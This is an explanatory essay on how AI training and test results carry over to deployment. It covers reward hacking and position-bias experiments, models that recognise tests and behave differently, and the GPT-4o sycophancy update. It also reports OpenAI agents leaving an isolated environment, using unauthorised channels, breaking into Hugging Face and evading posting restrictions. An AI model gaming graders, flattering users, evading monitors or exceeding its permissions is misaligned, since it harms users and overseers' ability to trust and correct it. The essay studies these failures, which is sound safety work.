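Some readers think Turner underestimates reward-seeking. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern for the view that reward *is* the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter. Turner revised part of his argument in 2025, adding a note that he had not understood how pretraining lets thoughts about reward occur from the start, so that training might well reinforce them. He still predicts that ordinary reward training won't turn a model into a reward optimizer,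 and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model changed its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

Pretraining makes CoinRun weaker evidence about language models, which could be either more or less likely than the game agent to learn the wrong goal. Pretraining may give a language model a representation of the intended goal that the game agent could not have, but it also gives the model information about graders, so its outputs can be aimed at their approval.

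### Always option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned GSM8K, a set of school math problems, into multiple-choice questions with four options, and trained models on 1,266 of them with GRPO. For some copies of each model, the correct answer was always option A. Only correct answers were rewarded, but always choosing A earned as much reward as solving the problems. Other copies trained on the same questions with the options shuffled. The test had 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

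The ten models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. After training on questions whose correct answer was always A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 per cent of the time and was right 26 per cent of the time, about the score it would get by always choosing A. When the position of the correct answer was shuffled in training, it chose A 33 per cent of the time and was right 67 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 31 per cent after training with every answer at A, compared with 82 per cent after shuffled training. The larger Qwen models kept their high accuracy and did not favour A much.

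Language models can write out their reasoning, which makes it easier to check whether they have lost the skill. In one problem, a Qwen model had to find how much more one juice box cost than another. It correctly worked out that the difference was 2 dollars, which was option D, but then answered A. Mishra and colleagues counted such mismatches in two ways, by comparing the final number in the reasoning with the correct one and by having another language model judge the reasoning. The table gives mismatches as a percentage of all test answers.

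| Model | Number check, shuffled training | Number check, always A | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 28.6 | 11.4 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 19.3 | 5.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 29.1 |

After the always-A training, about 74 per cent of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers were wrong. Its reasoning had still reached the right result in 39 per cent of these according to the number check, and in 58 per cent according to the judge. The copy trained with shuffled options got 67 per cent of the questions right, so the model seems to have kept much of its skill but lost some. How much it lost is uncertain because the two counts disagree, and for Qwen2.5-3B they differ by a factor of more than three. The judge may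 overcount mismatches between reasoning and answer, since it reported them in 31 per cent of the answers from a small Gemma model trained with shuffled options.

The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues then asked it to choose between a career of killing people for money and one of honest work. It chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The model had learned to prefer the letter, regardless of the option's content. This test used a single prompt, and most of the larger models hardly ever gave the harmful answer.

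The training schedule may have made the models unusually likely to learn the shortcut. At first they had to answer with just a letter, without reasoning, so choosing A was far easier than solving the problem. They reasoned before answering only in the last stage, whereas models in ordinary reward training usually do so from the start.

### Beliefs about the grader

A language model might also learn to seek the approval of whatever grades its answers. As long as this grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour whether it is pursuing the grader's approval or the developers' intentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing the model's beliefs. The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model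 o3 from a training run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training.

They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader prefers some feature $f$, such as a certain way of writing loops in code, and that the developers prefer the opposite. For the other copy, the claims were reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, defines the result as

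$$\text{grader gap}=\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here $\mathrm{rate}_f$ is how often the output has the feature, and the brackets show what the grader $G$ and the developers $D$ supposedly prefer. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's supposed preference more than the developers'. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in the same way with users in place of developers.

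On questions of coding style, the gap tended to grow during reward training. Similar gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints are just more influenced by documents.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had seen documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if the grader in them rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task hadn't taught it to do so. The belief that the grader rewards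 honesty mostly stopped it.

This does not make o3 a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues measure whether beliefs about the grader change what the model does, but their measure does not distinguish valuing approval for its own sake from using it for some other purpose. One of their transcripts comes close to showing reward optimization in Turner's sense. A user asks for an odd number, a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. The model gives the rewarded answer instead of completing the task, but the team picked the transcript by hand, so it doesn't show that the model reliably behaves this way.

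Moving the coin away from the wall worked in CoinRun, but a similar remedy may not work for language models. A model that correctly predicts what its grader wants earns the full reward on every training task, however varied the tasks are. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues doubt that broader training data would be enough to remove reward-seeking.

### How much carried over

Goal misgeneralisation did carry over from game-playing agents to language models. When the correct answer was always option A, rewarding correct answers produced models that chose by position, although they could still solve many of the problems. Predicting this required very little similarity between the two kinds of system, because a model earned the same reward whether it solved the problem or just picked A. That overlap was complete and deliberate, but models can also pick up less artificial cues. In one experiment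 from *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models saw harmful and harmless prompts in different writing styles. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, they learned to go by the style and not by any principle of safety.

The frequency of the failure did not carry over from CoinRun to language models. In CoinRun the failure was consistent across random seeds, but equally ambiguous rewards led some language models to choose A almost every time and had almost no effect on others. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-8B was badly affected and the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B much less so. How often the failure occurs in commercial training also depends on how often the rewards there are ambiguous, which none of these experiments measured.

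The mechanism carried over only in part from game-playing agents to language models. Both can misgeneralise because the reward does not distinguish between two goals, but what determines which goal a system learns varies even among small agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained convolutional networks to find coloured shapes in mazes, but shape usually mattered more than colour.

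Brown and Young's agents also support the argument that earlier training changes what later rewards select. Most of their 108 agents trained in two stages, with a different object as the goal in each. The researchers then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects and gave each object a score $s$, such that the agent chooses $A$ over $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

The scores predicted the more frequent choice about 90 per cent of the time for pairs left out of the fitting, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even in situations that training had never covered. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and agents that already favoured one feature had more difficulty learning to favour new ones. Reversing the order of the stages could change the outcome significantly.

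Mishra and colleagues saw similar persistence when they gave their always-A models 200 more training steps with shuffled options. Some models recovered, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84 per cent of the MMLU questions. Earlier training therefore matters in both kinds of system, though CoinRun's agent had none before its rewards began. To find out which goal a language model has learned, a developer has to test it on inputs where the possible goals lead to different answers, as Mishra and colleagues did by shuffling the options.

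## From pre-release tests to deployment

Companies test a model before releasing it and use the results to predict how it will behave with users. OpenAI made such a prediction in April 2025 about an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

### An update that passed its tests

The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which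 had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and does not report a training run that left out only the new reward.

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some experts who tested the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, so these experts had no figures to support their impression, and OpenAI relied on the users' reactions instead.

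This was mostly a failure of construct validity rather than external validity. The A/B test took place in the target setting, with real users and real requests, but it measured whether people liked the model, not whether the model was sycophantic. It also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had just rewarded, so a model that had learned to flatter its way to good ratings would do well on the test.

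A change of setting caused some of the trouble. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A user may enjoy flattery in one reply but suffer from it over months, and ratings of single replies can't reveal this. People were also using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Several of the changes had looked beneficial individually, but a change's effect may differ once a developer combines it with others.

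OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which had lacked them. It also decided that bad behaviour could block a launch even when A/B results were good, and it planned an early trial phase for volunteers. Unlike a new set of test prompts, a longer trial would help detect effects that build up over time.

### Models that recognise a test

A test of the right outcome can still mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, complicated an experiment that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. They trained models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to comply) using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason from written rules before it acts. The rules forbade covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to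 the task.

The models behaved better on tests after this training, but they often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, the paper on the experiment, therefore estimated how much this awareness mattered. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts, the researchers inserted remarks about being tested into the models' reasoning, or removed them, and the rate of covert actions changed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) adds that removing the awareness reliably increased misbehaviour. Editing the reasoning gives better evidence than comparing answers that mention a test with answers that don't, because those answers may differ in other ways too. However, a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and deleting remarks doesn't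 remove that suspicion.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the model takes its situation for a test. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is

$$m=q\,m_{\mathrm{aware}}+(1-q)\,m_{\mathrm{unaware}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the cases it classifies as likely tests and in 10 per cent of all others. If it classifies 80 per cent of test cases but only 5 per cent of real conversations as likely tests, it will misbehave in 2.8 per cent of test cases and about 9.6 per cent of real conversations.

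Comparing the model before and after training doesn't solve the problem. Suppose training raises $q$, the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, from 2 to 80 per cent and changes nothing else. The measured rate then falls from 9.8 to 2.8 per cent, but users notice no difference. Pearl and Bareinboim's reweighting formula could in principle correct for this by treating cases with and without suspicion as separate groups. But that requires knowing when the model is suspicious, and researchers see only what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open models all distinguished internally between evaluation and deployment, whether or not they mentioned it.

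Reward training can raise $q$. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its reward training for capabilities, before any safety training. In tests of the model's conduct, the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training contained no tasks of that kind. Metagaming, their broader term for reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, increased in capability tests as well. It also increased where the length of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

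The effects of later safety training varied widely between tests. In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of answers between the late capability checkpoint and the released o3, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or only stopped writing about the grader. In another test, where a high score would supposedly prevent the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misconduct from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

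Anthropic used a method that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic's researchers found internal representations that became active in artificial-looking scenarios and suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement.

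The effect may not be general. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which inserting or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on open reasoning models. Telling a model outright that it is being tested has a more consistent effect. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), all 20 models became less willing to start a war when the prompt mentioned an alignment test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a similar note reduced the measured bias of almost every model. Such a statement is a stronger cue than most tests contain.

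Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study from November 2026 in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

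The models' success depended on how they identified the purpose of the test. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they identified it correctly, but in only 22.8 per cent when they misidentified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so some of the gap may have other causes. Still, a developer can't assume that a test gives either a lower or an upper limit on misbehaviour in use.

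A model could also hide a dangerous capability by deliberately doing badly on tests for it. Kumari describes this concern, from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

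### Good conduct beyond its training domain

The experiments on emergent misalignment tested whether narrow bad behaviour spreads, and Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied the same question for good behaviour in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations in which a model had to show a trait such as honesty, openness to correction or concern for human welfare, often under pressure, for example from a user who wanted it to overstate a scientific result. The conversations covered health, education, law, engineering and other fields.

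The team at OpenAI mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reward training. They also trained comparison models from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing but without the new material. This rules out the possibility that any extra training would have worked as well. The model trained with the new material improved on new conversations of the same sort, as expected, and also did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception, reward hacking and harmful advice.

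Two further runs tested how far the improvement could spread. A model trained only on health conversations improved in other areas, including reward hacking and deception. A second model, whose training left out health and science, still improved on health tests scored against criteria written by doctors. In both runs, training on some subjects led to improvement in others, which was not true of the abilities of most mathematics-trained models. One possible reason is that honesty requires much the same behaviour in medical and legal conversations, even though the two require different knowledge.

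The improvement also survived some attempts to undo it. Prompts to play a harmful character worsened the model's behaviour less than the comparison model's, while both responded equally well to prompts for *helpful* medical answers. The team then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The model with beneficial training kept most of its good behaviour outside medicine, while the other model's behaviour got much worse. But the other model in this test had received no reward training, so Jagadeesh and colleagues can't yet separate the effect of the beneficial conversations from that of reward training in general.

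The count of 44 out of 53 is good evidence about the direction of change on tests of this kind, but it is weaker than it may appear. The benchmarks all measure the same trained model, so an accident of one training run could affect many of the results at once. They also measure only how the model behaves in tests. Training on conversations that probe a model's honesty might teach it to be honest or to notice when it is being probed, and either would raise its scores. Distinguishing the two would require the methods used on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, or a comparison with real conversations with users.

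### Failures that appeared in internal use

An AI company's own staff are often a new model's first users. In 2026, OpenAI gave some employees a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access after the model misbehaved in ways that none of the existing pre-release tests had captured.

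In one case, the instructions were to post results only on Slack, the company's internal message service. The model spent about an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then published the results on a public website, as the benchmark's rules required. Earlier models had given up at such obstacles. In other cases, each step looked acceptable on its own, but the whole sequence was plainly something nobody would have approved.

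A short test is a poor guide to how a persistent model will behave on a long task. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to get past a restriction has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. A model that gives up after 10 attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of getting through, while one that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but a capable model may learn from its failures and do better. A short test also never reaches the situations that arise after an hour of trying, so the overlap condition is not met and reweighting the test results cannot supply the missing cases.

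OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. However, the designers already knew about these situations, so the replay is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

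That account appeared on 20 July 2026 and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since the model's return. On the same day, OpenAI's investigators found that other OpenAI agents were connected with an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these agents had been taking an internal test of their hacking skills without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products. They left their isolated environment, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into outside systems to look for solutions. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

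After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this evaluation. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. The product's set-up is thus a powerful effect modifier, and applying the rate from the bare evaluation to ChatGPT would greatly overestimate the danger there. The opposite inference is just as bad, because good behaviour in the product provided little assurance about the company's own evaluations, where the agents could reach real networks. Even if a hundredfold reduction takes a rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 (again, invented figures), a million runs still produce about a hundred incidents.

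When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found some warning signs. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more frequent. OpenAI thinks rewards reinforced the cheating and that this may have contributed to the attack. The difficulty of the evaluation probably contributed too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. An average success rate over all the tasks would not show what a persistent agent does when it cannot succeed.

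Many of the agents already had the required answer but kept attacking outside systems because they thought the grader would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. This was metagaming based on a mistaken belief, as in the study of warnings, and it had consequences outside the test.

An OpenAI team had noticed the unauthorised messages in late May, before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on 27 June led staff to similar activity, but they decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI wasn't running its system for monitoring models' reasoning on these evaluations. The company calculates that the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Most of these findings are the company's own, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent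 six days at OpenAI forming a separate view of the agents' behaviour, which they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Developers can make tests more like deployment by using situations that occurred in deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. They then had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model measured how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team used these rates to forecast how often each kind would occur after release. Once the model was released, they graded its real conversations in the same way and compared the results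 with the forecast.

Researchers replayed about 1.3 million conversations with successive models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series to predict how rates of misbehaviour would change on deployment. The usual alternative was to test models on prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past. In the 13 cases where the two methods could be compared and the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the older method in 7. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay was right in 84 per cent of cases where the rate changed by at least half.

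For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The table gives some of these forecasts, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Producing hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
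| Stating facts that its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast was excellent, whereas assuming no change would have missed a threefold increase. The last was too low by a factor of 21. For encouraging emotional reliance, which is close to what went wrong with GPT-4o, the forecast was a slight fall, but the actual rate more than doubled. Replay was more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and it was no more accurate on average. It did best where the rate changed a lot, which is where a forecast is most useful, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates those will be.

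Williams and colleagues could separate two sources of error. Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate when model $X$ continues conversations that people had with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ the rate when $X$ is in use. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right is the error from using conversations with the older model, GPT-5.2, and the second is the error from imitating the conditions in ChatGPT imperfectly. They correspond roughly to the state-displacement and response errors of a simulator. The imperfect imitation caused the largest mistakes. With a perfect imitation, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects these mistakes came from a difference in the software that generated the replies, which it has since corrected.

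Replay also greatly reduced signs of evaluation awareness. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of cases in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. On all three measures of awareness, the values for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team had another language model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, and records of earlier responses. They then used a third model to distinguish real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6 per cent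 of cases without these aids and in 49.5 per cent with all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

Companies keep their users' conversations private, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With it, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Outside researchers can therefore make rough forecasts for chatbots without the company's help, but nobody has shown that such old conversations work for agents. For coding agents, *Trace2Eval* (2026) builds tests from more recent records of real use, which cover a broader mix of tasks than SWE-bench, a standard test made up mainly of programming and bug fixing.

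These samples will usually miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Replay also covers only the next reply, so it misses harm that develops over a long exchange, and it can't include requests that people will make only once a more capable model exists. The GPT-4o trial had the same weaknesses, though replay measures far more outcomes.

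Replays may not stay realistic either. In December 2026, Infobae reported OpenAI's warning that each generation of models is better at recognising tests, and that models can recognise even a replay of real conversations if simulated tools respond inconsistently. The close match in awareness for GPT-5.2 may therefore not hold for its successors. OpenAI now combines fixed tests and observation of real use with AI agents that search for failures, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. These agents can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it, because what they find depends on the access and computing power they get.

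## From simulated robots to physical ones

To replay coding sessions, OpenAI had to simulate the tools its models called. Robot researchers have to simulate the physical world, because reward training takes a huge number of attempts and a real robot makes them slowly, wears out, and can damage itself or hurt someone. A simulator runs faster than real time and lets many copies of the robot practise at once. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI project that completed about 13,000 years of simulated practice in several months.

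The simulator is the source, the physical robot is the target, and they differ in several ways:

- Friction. Rubik's Cubes of different makes vary greatly in how easily a slightly misaligned face will turn.
- Delay. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than a metre in 40 milliseconds, a typical time for an onboard computer to react.
- Sensor noise. Fast flight blurs the camera's images, and the drone's estimate of its own position drifts.
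- Contact. Simulators only approximate collisions, and the one OpenAI used lets solid objects sink slightly into each other.

Each error may be small, but over a long task they can compound, as the simulation lemma allows.

### Fitting, randomising and correcting

The obvious remedy is to measure the real robot and adjust the simulator until it matches, which engineers call system identification. OpenAI's team sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one and recorded how the joints moved. The movements visibly differed. A real finger bends first at the joint nearer the palm, whereas in the simulator both joints moved about equally. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger, then looked for the settings $\lambda$ that minimised the typical error in joint position $q$ over the $T$ recorded moments:

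$$\hat\lambda=\arg\min_\lambda\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(q_t^{\mathrm{real}}-q_t^{\mathrm{sim}}(\lambda)\big)^2}$$

This works for anything people can measure and model. A Rubik's Cube was too complicated to model precisely because its 26 outer pieces press on one another, so the team matched it only roughly in simulation.

Domain randomisation compensates for what the fitted simulator leaves out. It varies the simulator's properties from one training episode to the next, in the hope that the real world will resemble conditions the policy was trained on. By the end of OpenAI's training, the simulated cube's width ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres, its weight from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from about 60 to 140 per cent of its true strength. Developers train language-model agents in several environments for a similar reason, but a physical simulator can vary one property at a time.

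Randomising the simulated training images made the hand's vision network slightly less accurate in simulation but usable on real images. A network trained on unvaried simulated images misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images. With randomised lighting, colours and camera positions, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

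For the policy that moves the fingers, randomisation seems to work partly through memory. In simulated tests, the policy's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds each. Wiping its memory slowed it down again. Akkaya and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. After the policy had handled the cube for a short time, these predictions were over 80 per cent accurate. The policy had evidently learned to estimate the properties of the cube it was holding and adjust to them.

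OpenAI automated the choice of how widely to vary each property. Training began with a single simulated world, based on measurements of the real hand. The program then repeatedly set one property to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly.

The third remedy is to correct the simulator with data from the real robot. Researchers run a trained policy on the robot, record where the simulator's predictions were wrong, add a model of those errors to the simulator, and continue training in the corrected simulator. This takes some real data, but far less than training on the robot from the start.

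### OpenAI's robot hand

Before the cube, OpenAI tested its robot hand on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or took too long. The table gives the average number of successes per trial. Each newly tested policy had 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones.

| Policy | In simulation | On the real hand |
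|---|---|---|
| Earlier OpenAI policy, original results | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| The same policy, tested again | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic ranges, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer training | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

With the same training time and settings, the policy trained with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation than the one trained with large automatic ranges, but the latter did about five times as well in reality. Much of this difference is explained by the simulated test, which used the hand-chosen ranges. It therefore tested the first policy on its own training distribution, a weakness shared by random splits of a benchmark.

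The earlier policy shows that a successful transfer to hardware may not last. Nobody had retrained it, but its average on the real hand fell from 18.8 to 4.0. Akkaya and colleagues presume that changes they had since made to the robot and the simulator caused the drop. Ten trials is a small sample, but a drop this large is hard to explain by chance alone.

The cube was much harder. Existing software worked out which moves would solve it, and the hand only had to carry them out. A full scramble took 43 successful moves, 26 of them turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six trials out of ten and all of it in two. If every move had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 96 per cent per move would give the 20 per cent for the full sequence. (Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between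 about 3 and 56 per cent.)

Even these results relied on a special cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. When cameras supplied that information instead, the hand completed half of the sequence in two trials and never all of it. The policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8 moves. The team noticed that the best policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, before its memory held much information about the cube, and after getting stuck on a difficult turn. The hand could still make several moves while wearing a rubber glove or with some fingers tied together, but the team did not count how often.

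### A drone that raced champions

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, took almost the opposite approach with Swift, a system that raced a drone through seven gates on a 75-metre lap using only its onboard sensors and computer. They modelled the air forces, battery and motor controller in detail, fitted the aerodynamic model to flights on the race track itself, and did not randomise the drone's physical properties in training.

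Training rewarded the drone for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view, and penalised crashes. The first round took 50 minutes on one workstation. The policy then flew the real track using its exact position from a motion-capture system, which tracks the drone with external sensors. The team used three such flights, about 50 seconds in total, to identify two kinds of error. The drone's real acceleration differed from the simulated one in a largely predictable way, and its own estimate of its position drifted in a partly random way. The team added both errors to the simulator and trained the policy further. A second round of correction changed the simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

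Simulated tests suggest how much the correction mattered. With idealised physics and perfect information about position, every method completed the track. With more realistic physics or sensor errors, Swift still always finished, but three rival methods, including one that had used domain randomisation, could not complete a single lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured Swift, which had trained on real data that the others lacked. When they gave the rivals the same model of sensor errors, all of them improved, but only Swift reliably completed the track. These results don't show that correction is the better remedy in general, because Swift's designers had to prepare for only one drone and one track and could measure both closely, while OpenAI's team had a cube that nobody could model accurately.

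In real races against three human champions, Swift won 15 out of 25. It lost four by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two by being slower. The policy received no information about the other drone, so no one could have predicted the collisions with opponents from the laps it completed in simulation. Swift also wasn't trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can often keep flying after one. Its vision system relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change of lighting could make it fail. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* summarises a commentary in which Guido de Croon adds wind and less clearly defined gates to the unsolved problems.

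The correction step required motion capture, which supplied the drone's true position to compare with its estimates. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) raced a drone against a human pilot in an arena without motion capture. The human won, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds against the drone's 5.60. But their drone followed a precomputed path using a conventional controller rather than a reward-trained policy, so this is only indirect evidence about how Swift would have done there.

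### Does the simulator pick the right robot?

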